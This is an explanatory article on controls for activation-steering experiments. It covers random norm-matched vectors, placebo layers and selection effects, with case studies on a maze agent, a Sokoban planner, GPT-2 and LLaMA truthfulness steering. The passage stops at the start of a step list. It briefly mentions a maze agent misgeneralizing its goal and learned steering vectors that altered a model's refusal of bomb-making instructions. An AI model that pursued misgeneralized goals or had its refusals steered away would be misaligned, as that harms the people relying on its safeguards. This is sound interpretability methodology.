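# Experimental controls for activation interventions: random directions, norm matching and dose-response

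## Activation interventions and what a control must rule out

An activation intervention is an experiment in which a researcher changes the internal numbers of a neural network while it runs and observes what the network does. The method is easy to apply and seems to reveal causes. If adding a list of numbers makes a language model friendlier, or makes a game-playing agent head somewhere else, those numbers evidently affected its behavior. Some researchers go further and conclude that they have changed what the system pursues. How well the experiment supports that conclusion depends on its controls, which are comparison runs that share some features of the real intervention and lack others. For example, a control might make a change of the same size in a meaningless direction.

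### Changing a network from the inside

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and the arrow's length is its norm. Most interventions act on the residual stream, the activation vector that every layer reads from and adds its result to. After the last layer, the network converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

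Steering by addition changes the running vector at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient that sets the sign and strength of the intervention. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtained a steering vector by running a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately and subtracting the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added and the weights unchanged, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

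Two single words differ in more than sentiment, so researchers usually average over many pairs of prompts to get a contrastive vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built one for gender from at least thirty pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that all the pairs share, including those the researcher didn't intend.

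A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without opposed prompts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which it is active. If a feature is active on passages about Paris and almost nowhere else, they call it a Paris feature. Adding its direction should make the model more likely to write about Paris.

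Directional ablation removes something instead of adding it:

h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length one, and h·v̂ measures how far the activation h extends along it. Suppose one direction separates Chinese text from English, and the activation for a Chinese sentence extends 12 units along it. Ablation reduces this to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the model still writes Chinese, it did not need that direction at that layer. Srivastav (2026) studied this case in *Steering the Language Axis*, but set h·v̂ to its average over both languages instead of to zero. The choice can matter because, if activations of every kind sit near 30 along some direction, setting them to zero shifts them by 30 units, to a value that ordinary text might never produce.

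### Four claims

Write-ups of steering experiments slide easily between four claims of increasing strength:

1. The output changed.
2. The output changed because of this direction.
3. The behaviour changed in the intended way.
4. The goal changed.

Running the same prompts without the intervention is enough to show that the output changed. To attribute the change to the chosen direction, a researcher must also perturb the activations in other directions and find a smaller effect. An effect's specificity is the degree to which it depends on the chosen direction rather than on perturbation in general. Showing that the direction affects the intended behaviour requires further evidence, because a direction can have a highly specific effect that has little to do with its label.

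A goal change is a change in what the system's behaviour is directed at, as opposed to a change in one output, habit or skill. Suppose a chess program starts losing after an edit. It may have become worse at chess, or it may have acquired a habit that happens to lose games, such as bringing the queen out early. Or its play may now be directed at losing, in which case it should lose to very different opponents in very different ways, and should throw away winning positions with some skill. Comparing the edit with a random vector or an irrelevant concept cannot separate these cases, because a bad habit can depend on one direction as closely as a new aim can. The controls described below therefore cannot show on their own that a goal has changed. That also requires tests in varied situations where the supposed new goal predicts different actions.

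In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set out a series of increasingly demanding tests, though none of them tests for goals. For the most demanding one, they trained a language model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves, flipped the bit inside the network without changing the visible text, and then varied the next move. In two versions of the task, the model's next state was the one that follows from the flipped bit and the actual move in 80% and 91% of cases. Random edits confined to the same number of dimensions produced that state in about 2% of cases. A vector that merely pushed towards one answer could not have produced this pattern, because the correct result depended on the move. An equivalent test for goals is much harder to design because a goal has no such known update rule.

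### Rival explanations

At least five other explanations can account for an apparently successful intervention. Each calls for a different control.

| Rival explanation | Control that tests it | Claim that the control supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size has the same effect | Random vectors of equal norm; the same vector with its sign reversed; a placebo layer | This direction mattered |
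| The model has lost a capability | Unrelated benchmarks and coherence checks at the same strength | The behaviour changed as intended |
| The vector favours certain answer tokens | The same vector with the answer letters reassigned; free-text answers | The behaviour changed as intended |
| The vector carries a second concept | Unrelated-concept vectors; prompts on which the two concepts predict opposite results | This direction mattered, and for the stated reason |
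| The researcher reported the best of many layers and strengths | Selection on one set of prompts and testing on another | Whichever claim the researcher is making |

A placebo layer is one where the hypothesis predicts the same intervention will have little or no effect. An unrelated-concept vector is computed the same way as the steering vector, but from prompts about an irrelevant concept. Coherence means the steered model still produces sensible output.

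### Relative strength and random directions

Testing for general disturbance requires measuring the size of the intervention. Its relative strength is the norm of the added vector divided by the typical norm of the activation. Suppose a model has 4,096-dimensional activations, as Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B do, and the activation at the chosen layer has norm 100. Adding a vector of norm 16 gives a relative strength of 16/100 = 0.16. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, the new norm is √(100² + 16²), or about 101.3, so the activation barely grows but turns by about 9 degrees.

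In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the norms of unscaled steering vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm across Qwen3 models. The same coefficient could therefore produce a change more than twice as large, relative to the activation norm, in one model as in another. Using the same coefficient for every model, together with a fixed layer and a crude measure of success, made larger models appear easier to steer. The trend vanished when Wu and colleagues corrected any one of these three choices.

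A steering vector of modest relative strength can still be much larger than the changes that occur naturally in a model's activations. Shih and colleagues compared two effective steering vectors with the change in the models' own activations when the prompt properly demonstrated the task. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to that size.

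A norm-matched random control replaces the steering vector with a vector that also has norm 16 but points in a random direction. The 4,096 squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each averages 1/4,096. The root-mean-square component along any chosen direction is therefore 1/64. At norm 16, the random vector has a typical component of 16/64 = 0.25 along the steering direction, compared with 16 for the steering vector. These components are nearly normally distributed, so even the best aligned of a hundred random vectors will usually reach only about 0.6.

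In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed the cosine, a measure of alignment from −1 to 1, between their steering vector and each of 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, which matches the formula 1/√d for the model's 5,120 dimensions.

This geometry makes a random vector a clean control for size, because it moves the activation exactly as far as the steering vector does but has almost no component along it. When Srivastav steered a Qwen model from English towards Chinese, 99.4% of the characters it produced were Chinese, compared with 2.7% under a random vector of equal norm. This rules out the explanation that any push of that size at that layer makes the model write Chinese. The effects of many random vectors form a null distribution against which a researcher can judge the steering vector's effect.

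The same geometry makes the random vector a weak control for nearly everything else. Its typical component is 0.25 along the steering direction, and the same along the directions for favouring answer A, for a hostile tone and for contradicting the user. Suppose that the later layers respond strongly to only a hundred directions. A random vector of norm 16 has a component of only about 16 × √(100/4,096) = 2.5 in the space those directions span, and the rest of it lies where the network hardly responds. A vector made from real activations may have most of its length in the responsive space. It will then tend to have a larger effect than random vectors, whether it carries the intended concept, some other concept or a preference for a letter.

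Perturbations of equal norm can also disturb the network by different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. One remedy is to build the control from real activations. Both they and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) use differences between the activations of unrelated texts, which keep the network's natural statistics but share no concept.

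Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with users who are wrong. They scaled every vector until it shifted the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. With this scaling, random directions averaged 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, so disturbance alone accounted for a good part of the change, though none of the 320 had as large an effect. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the steering vector produced 73% of its effect. The steering vector was therefore clearly more effective than random directions, but it was not the only effective direction, or even a sharply defined one.

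Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if the later layers ignore some direction, a researcher can add any amount of it to a steering vector without changing the output. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same behaviour, at least for interventions small enough that the network responds linearly. Their experiment is less persuasive. They added random vectors of length one and saw little change, but this was to be expected because those vectors are only a sixteenth as long as the steering vector in the worked example.

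Random directions are weaker still as a control for ablation. Ablating a random direction from an activation of norm 100 typically removes a component of 100/64, or about 1.6. If ablating the real direction removes 16, the control is a tenth the size of the intervention it should match, so finding that it has no effect is weak evidence.

Reversing the sign of the steering vector is a simple additional control. The reversed vector has the same norm and lies on the same line, so an effect specific to the direction should usually reverse too. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested contrastive vectors for seven behaviours in four models, and on multiple-choice questions they easily beat random vectors of equal norm. In free-text answers, however, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. When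 opposite interventions have the same effect, general disturbance is the more likely cause.

### What beating a random vector leaves open

Lost capability matters most when an intervention appears to succeed because the model stops doing something. A model that no longer carries out a harmful plan may have lost the ability to plan. Researchers therefore test unrelated skills at the same intervention strength, but the result depends on which skills they pick. Raj chose strengths that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, well over that limit. The sample was small, and only 14 of the 56 individual settings showed a clear drop.

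A preference for certain answer tokens is harder to notice, because it can produce the same results as a successful intervention. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so a vector that carried the concept "expected" should push towards whichever letter now stood for it. Averaged over four models, the vectors mostly pushed towards the old letters. Across five reassignments, the shift towards the old letter was between 3.00 and 4.13 log-likelihood units, while the shift towards the right meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

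Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effects of random vectors of equal norm from these figures, so the standard control could not have exposed the problem. On another dataset, of moral judgements about actions, the vectors' effects depended on meaning rather than letters, so researchers have to measure which one matters in each case.

Averaging over a contrastive set can add a second concept to the vector. If every "honest" example also contradicts the user, the vector will contain contradiction as well as honesty. Luo and colleagues checked for this by giving two models the same facts twice, once with a user who held the wrong answer and once with a user who held the right one. They scored the results in two ways, which made four comparisons. In all four, steering raised support for the correct answer when the user was wrong, so an evaluation that used only mistaken users would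 have recorded four successes. But in three of the four, steering also lowered support for the correct answer when the user was right, which fits a vector for opposing the user better than a vector for telling the truth.

Vectors for unrelated concepts test whether any meaningful direction would produce the same effect. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which studies whether language models report injected pain states, used vectors for ocean, bread and music, scaled to the norm of the pain vector. An effect that also appears with one of these vectors is not specific to pain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three vectors had cosines of at most 0.03 with the pain vector. Joy (0.24) and anger (0.16) served as closer comparisons.

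Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and compared their steering vector with a random vector and a vector for a different task, both scaled to the same norm. On a scale where 1 is the effect of restoring the correct activations at every later layer, the steering vector scored 0.544, the random vector 0.175 and the different task's vector 0.665. The random control alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to the steering vector's direction. In a Llama model, on a translation task, the right vector scored 0.824 and the wrong task's vector −0.028. One task per model is too little to show which pattern is typical, but the Qwen result shows that a steering vector can beat a random vector without beating a vector for an unrelated concept.

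Selecting the best result from a search can undermine any of these comparisons. Raj searched nine layers and eight nonzero coefficients for each behaviour, which gives 72 chances to find an effect. If a vector did nothing and the 72 results were independent noise, the best of them would still average about 2.4 standard errors above zero. A random vector tested only at the winning setting does not benefit from this selection.

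Searching for a layer and strength can still work better than fixing the layer by hand, if the chosen settings are tested on separate concepts. When Wu and colleagues fixed the layer at two-thirds of the network's depth, the share of concepts that passed their steering tests varied between 0.25 and 0.88 across five model sizes. When they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, using a larger set of concepts, the share stayed between 0.71 and 1.00, and the chosen layer was at about four-fifths of the depth in every model.

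Raj also fixed each layer and strength before testing on new questions. The average gain in the probability of the targeted answer was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones, so the steering effects were not products of the search. The capability results were less consistent. The strictest limit allowed a loss of no more than one percentage point on any of the three benchmarks. Of the 24 settings that had met it, only 9 did so again on new questions, though wide error margins at that sample size may explain part of the shortfall.

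## Redirecting a maze solver and a Sokoban planner

Game-playing agents provide the most literal cases of activation interventions that seem to change a goal. In a maze, the goal is a place, so anyone can watch whether the agent goes there. But an agent that changes course after an edit does not necessarily have a new goal. The network may no longer represent the object the agent was heading for, or may represent it in the wrong square. Or the network may represent the object correctly, and the agent may plan a different route to the same goal.

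Testing the agent in different situations can distinguish these interpretations. An agent with a false input should behave like an unedited agent in a maze where the false information is true. An agent with a new plan should still complete the original task. An agent with a new goal should reach it from many starting points and around new obstacles, even while the network correctly represents the old target.

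### Subtracting the cheese

The maze experiments date from early 2023, shortly before Turner and colleagues applied the same kind of subtraction to language models. The experiments used a network from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During this network's training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes runs towards the top right instead.

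Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the source of this mixed behaviour. They first examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. Using three distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner, they correctly predicted in 82.4% of cases whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

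The network takes in an image of the whole maze and has no memory of earlier steps. Its layers are convolutional, so each activation depends only on a neighbourhood of the layer below, and the activations keep the layout of the image. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" at this layer by running the network with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first.

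They then subtracted this vector at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right instead.

The random-vector control for this result appears in the blog post that preceded the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), but not in the paper. They added random numbers of similar size to the entries of the cheese vector, and the mouse's movements became incoherent. The mouse still navigated competently after they subtracted the cheese vector, so general disturbance is a poor explanation of the effect. The control is rough, however, because the post illustrates it with one maze, gives no success rate and matches the size of the entries rather than the norm. The cheese affects only activations within a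 certain distance of it, so random numbers spread over the whole grid would also disturb regions that the cheese vector does not change.

Cheese vectors from other mazes make a better control because they are computed the same way and represent the same concept. A vector from one maze had no effect in a second maze with the cheese elsewhere, but it worked in a third with the cheese in the same square. Mini and colleagues found that transfer generally required the cheese to be within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector for a general attraction to cheese should have worked everywhere. Adding the cheese vector also changed nothing, although a general attraction vector should have made the mouse seek cheese more often. There was room for an increase, because the unedited mouse misses the cheese in almost three in ten of the mazes with a fork.

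Grietzer proposed that the vector hides the cheese at one location. To test this, the team compared the edited mouse with an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. The mice behaved alike in two of the mazes shown and differently in a third. This comparison can distinguish hiding the cheese from removing the mouse's goal of reaching it better than any random vector could, and the results mostly support the first explanation.

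Much of the agreement follows from arithmetic. When the mouse is at its starting square, subtracting the cheese vector from the activations with cheese gives exactly the activations without it. The blog post argues that the intervention is still not trivial, because the cancellation need not hold once the mouse moves. But in a convolutional network, the mouse and the cheese influence the same activations only when they are fairly close together. If both the starting square and the mouse's current square are far enough from the cheese, the subtraction still removes the cheese's entire effect on the activations.

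A commenter on the post argued that subtracting the cheese from the input image would erase it, so the method should work at every layer until the network begins to plan. Turner had tried all the available layers and kept the one that looked interesting, and later recalled that the others had not given good results. This is puzzling because an earlier layer that carries the whole image should allow an even cleaner deletion. The published experiments cover only the chosen layer, so they provide no placebo layer and do not resolve the puzzle.

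The choice of network was less of a problem. In a follow-up post in March 2023, Turner reported that the method also worked on the other networks in the set, which differed in how widely the cheese had been spread during training. The exception was a network trained with the cheese always in the corner square, which never detoured toward the cheese even without the intervention. Success was judged by eye. Turner had predicted with 80% confidence that at least seven of the fourteen other networks would show a visible effect.

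### Moving the target with one number

Subtraction can only make the mouse ignore something, so to draw it to a chosen square, Mini and colleagues looked through the 128 channels and found eleven whose positive activations tracked the cheese's location. They set one activation in one of these, channel 55, to +5.5 at the position corresponding to the chosen square. The channel's value at the cheese is usually around 0.6. The edit changed only one of 32,768 activations, but the mouse often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

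They measured success with the cheese removed from the maze. For each target square, they computed the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path, which is the constant probability per move that would give the same chance of completing the path. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. These are per-move probabilities, not success rates. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, chance of following the direct path all the way to the target, though the mouse could still arrive after a detour.

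The edit was much more likely to succeed when the target square was near the route from the starting point to the top-right corner. In the comments on the blog post, Turner guessed, without having run the statistics, that it would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Even for squares far from the route, the edit raised the score above that of the unedited network. Small edits to several channels worked better than a larger edit to one. Mini and colleagues had tuned the strengths of the edits for success, and for channel 55 they had done so by hand on a single maze.

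Varying the edit's position while keeping its size and channel fixed is a good control for disturbance. If the mouse's destination follows the position, the edit's size cannot explain where the mouse goes. Neither the paper nor the blog post reports the same edit in a channel that does not track the cheese, which would have tested whether a large positive number in any channel attracts the mouse.

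Mini and colleagues did use unrelated channels in another experiment. They replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a different maze, a procedure called resampling. If these channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should matter only when the cheese in the other maze is somewhere else. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched. For 30 mazes, they also resampled eleven randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in the probabilities of the moves:

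| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect of the cheese-tracking channels but not that of the random ones, so the tracking channels carry information about the cheese's location. The tracking channels also changed behaviour more than the random ones did when the location was the same, so they either carry other information too or have more influence on the output in general.

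### Was it a new goal?

The paper describes these edits as steering which goals the network pursues. A commenter on the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is is part of changing its cheese-seeking motivation. On this view, a motivation is whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a target that normally tracks the cheese. Grietzer added that several channels encode the cheese's location and seem to encourage the mouse to pursue it under slightly different conditions.

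The commenter accepted that motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. Such an agent might respond to a false belief with a complicated plan that nobody intended. Turner agreed that this was a limitation, but was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

Turner's definition is coherent, but it merges two readings that the experiment would need to separate: a changed goal and a false input. On a stricter definition of a goal change, the evidence points to a false input. The edited mouse behaves much as if there were cheese at the chosen square, and it ignores imaginary cheese in the same regions where it tends to ignore real cheese. There is no obvious reason why a new goal of reaching that square would fail in those same regions. Real cheese at the target also attracted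 the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did.

The strongest candidate for changing the mouse's goal is a second vector, which draws the mouse to the top-right corner. Turner computed it by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the original maze's activations from those for the edited maze. In one maze, the effect was small at a coefficient of 0.5 and strong at 1. At 5 and 10, the main change was in the right-most column, where the mouse went up instead of down. At 20, it tended to move down and left, away from the corner. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, just as adding the cheese vector had none. Turner's post reports no tests of random vectors at these strengths.

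Mini and colleagues suggest that this vector raises the priority of the top-right corner. It could equally make the network detect a nonexistent open path, since an open path is what distinguishes the two mazes. The vector often transfers between mazes, which fits the first account, but one failed transfer favours the second. In that case, a vector from a 3×3 maze drew the mouse to the centre of a much larger one. A small maze sits in the middle of the image, surrounded by walls, so its top-right corner lies near the centre of the large maze. In this case at least, the vector seems to have encoded a position in the image rather than a general preference for corners.

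A better test would use an agent that pursues several kinds of object. If an edit made it pursue a different kind wherever the researcher put that object, a false location could not explain the change. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later post that builds on the maze work, comes closer to this test. It reports that adding the same number everywhere in one channel completely redirects the agent's choice of target. Because the addition is uniform, it cannot work by placing an imaginary object in one square, but it could still be a false input of another kind. In this network, strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become much more positive once the agent has collected the objects there. Adding a positive number might therefore make an object register as already collected.

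### Steering a Sokoban planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit model of how the game works. The network plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times per move.

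Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to look for the network's plans. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe scores an answer k by multiplying the 32 activations at a square by a learned vector wₖ. The researchers then wrote a plan into the network by adding these vectors to its memory for chosen squares.

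Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. The unedited agent takes the short one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels the agent has two paths, and in "Box-Shortcut" levels one box has two routes to a target. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved that way.

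An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they repeated the interventions with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar norm. The table gives success rates over five trained and five random probes, with standard deviations for the random ones.

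| Level type | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent-Shortcut | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
| Agent-Shortcut | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box-Shortcut | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box-Shortcut | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The scoring rule does not count a disturbance that ruins the agent's play as a success, so such disruption cannot explain the successes. Even so, random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the success rates of the five random probes had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one probe must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels.

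One likely reason is that the control randomises the vector's direction but not the squares where the researchers add it. Any disturbance along the short route may discourage the agent from using it, leaving only the long route. It also matters that the vectors have only 32 dimensions. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with the trained one, roughly eleven times the figure for a 4,096-dimensional language model, so it can contain a fair amount of the trained direction by chance. The most convincing comparison is the Box-Shortcut result at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. Adding the trained vectors to squares away from both routes would have tested the role of location, but Bush and colleagues do not report this for these levels.

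The researchers did vary the strength of both trained and random vectors. The trained vectors worked best at intermediate strengths. Weak additions barely changed the plan. Strong ones failed, which the researchers attribute to activations unlike those the network normally produces. Adding direction vectors to more squares of the long route helped at low strength but hurt at high strength, which fits this explanation.

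### A new plan or an imaginary wall

An intervention counted as successful only if the agent still put every box on a target, so its goal was unchanged by definition. The agent took a worse route, so Bush and colleagues claim to have changed its plan rather than its goal. When they read the network's memory with the probes after four steps, they found a plan for the long route. This evidence is partly circular at the edited squares, because the probe reads the same direction that the researchers had just added. Planned moves at unedited squares are better evidence that the network built a new plan around the edit.

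Part of the intervention may act as a false input. The agent never steps onto a wall, so every wall square falls into the probe's "never" class. The "never" vector may therefore partly encode walls, and adding it to the short route may make that route appear blocked. A probe trained only on open squares would control for this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that certain channels in a similar Sokoban network store the future moves of boxes. Negative activations spread back from a wall along a planned route, and removing them made the agent ignore the wall. At least in that network, the information that a square is blocked is closely connected to the plan to avoid it.

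Bush and colleagues also tried the direction vectors alone, so an imaginary wall on the short route cannot explain any success that remained. Success fell in both types of level, but much more in Agent-Shortcut levels. The evidence for a changed plan is therefore stronger for the boxes' routes than for the agent's own path.

Another set of levels tested whether the edits could improve the agent's play. In these levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The unedited agent solved none of the 200 levels when it had to move immediately, but it solved most of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps, which gave the network time to compute. With direction vectors added, the agent solved levels without waiting. This improvement is harder to attribute to damage than a detour is, although a disturbance that merely prevented the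 first push might sometimes help too.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which studies a similar network, notes that simple hand-made levels mostly do not require long-term planning. It therefore tested its probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. The corridor levels partly address this objection, because the greedy move loses, but they are still small puzzles built around a single trap.

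The corridor levels also nearly provide a placebo layer. At layer 2, a vector for the agent stepping into the corridor worked very well, while a vector for pushing the box aside did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. A general disturbance at either layer would not easily produce this reversal. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at or just after layer 2, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

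## The first language-model steering vectors and random vectors of equal norm

Some of the maze researchers soon turned to language models and used a stricter random control. Turner and colleagues worked with GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per activation. They gave the random vector the same norm as the steering vector, whereas the maze experiments had matched only the size of the vector's entries.

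### Anger minus Calm

They built this vector the same way as the one from "Love" and "Hate", using the activations just before layer 20. Each word splits into two tokens, and the model puts a start marker in front, so the result is three vectors, one per position. The first is zero because both prompts begin with the same marker. The team multiplied the other two by 10 and added them to the opening positions of the prompt "I think you're". All three steered continuations they published were insults, while the unsteered ones were mild. They said they had slightly cherry-picked such demonstrations by choosing the best of three.

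With a coefficient of 1, the vector was about as long as the activations it was added to, so a coefficient of 10 gives a relative strength of nearly 10. The network rescales each activation before a layer reads it, which keeps the values from growing too large but reduces the original content to roughly a tenth of the total. The text probably stayed coherent because the vector changed only the first positions, and the model predicts the next word from the last position. When the team added a wedding vector at the end of a prompt instead, the model continued "I went up to my friend and said" with words such as "party" and "ceremony".

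To make a control vector, they drew random numbers from a normal distribution and scaled them, position by position, to the norm of the steering vector with a coefficient of 1. Adding it barely changed the text. One unsteered continuation began "right. I'm just not sure how to get there", and with the random vector the same sentence ended "how to make it work". But they had used ten times that norm when they steered the model to produce insults. When they enlarged the random vector to match, the output shifted noticeably (the model began to call Shrek "she") but stayed about as coherent as before. They didn't count angry continuations at that strength, so this fairer comparison relies on their reading of the samples.

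They did measure how much each vector disturbed the model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of token x before and after the change, and the sum is zero when the two distributions agree. On most of several dozen prompts, the anger vector produced a smaller divergence than the random vector, so a larger disturbance does not explain why it led the model to produce angry text.

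A vector made from the lower-case words "anger" and "calm" had little effect with a coefficient of 10, although the team judged its norm large enough. This is further evidence that size alone does not explain the insults. It also casts some doubt on the idea that the original vector carried the concept of anger, since the two pairs of words mean the same thing. Norm was also a poor predictor of damage to the text. One wedding vector reduced the text to fragments with a coefficient of 100, whereas "Anger" minus "Calm" left it readable at 2,000.

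Norm matching also helped test whether the vector merely inserted the two words into the prompt. The team took the difference between the raw word representations, before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This had almost no effect, but activations have much smaller norms at that stage. A difference taken before layer 2 made the text angrier, and scaling it up about 2.9 times to match the original vector's norm strengthened the effect. It still worked less well than the original, so the layers in between had contributed more than a larger norm.

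How useful a random-vector control is depends on the outcome being measured. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL to use wedding-related words in over 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without steering. Random noise is very unlikely to make a model talk about weddings, so comparing with the unsteered model is nearly enough. Noise can more easily change an outcome that has many possible causes. For example, it can stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

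### A random baseline for truthfulness

Truthfulness is an outcome of this second kind. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered the language model LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They found the attention heads (components that move information between positions) whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. They then shifted each chosen head's output by ασθ, rather than adding a vector directly to the residual stream. Here θ is a direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength.

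The score in the table multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by always declining to comment. The "mean difference" direction runs from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones. The "probe" direction comes from a classifier trained to distinguish true answers from false ones.

| Direction | Best α | Score | KL divergence |
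|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

With 817 questions, the standard error of a score near 30% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the random direction's 0.7-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues also searched for the best strength separately for each direction, so the random direction benefited from the same selection.

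The baseline is still not norm-matched. At the same α, the intervention shifts activations less along a direction where they vary less, and they probably vary less along a random direction than along the mean difference. The divergences fit this explanation, since the random direction disturbed the model's predictions less than a tenth as much. Li and colleagues therefore showed that the mean difference beats a random direction when each has its best α, but not what a random direction would do if it disturbed the model equally.

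In 2024, Mack, working with Turner, reported a similar contrast for vectors learned without word pairs or labelled answers. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes training a vector of fixed norm at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For most examples, the learned vector produced fluent but clearly different text at some intermediate norm. Random vectors with the same norm as the interesting learned ones usually either left the original answer unchanged or only rephrased it, and Mack found no norm at which they did better.

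Mack called this a subjective impression, and the selection of examples complicates it. In one experiment, Mack trained 32 vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions that the model normally refused. Most of these also just made the model rephrase its refusal, and the post concentrates on four that did something else. A fair comparison would set those four against the four most interesting of 32 random vectors. The learned vectors' larger effects inside the network are also expected, because Mack trained them to have such effects. The fluency of their outputs is more informative, since Mack did not train for it.

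### Running the control

These early tests reported a sample of text, a single score and an impression. A fuller version of the control takes six steps:

1. Choose the steering vector v, coefficient α, layer, token positions and scoring rule on one set of prompts, and set aside another set for the test.
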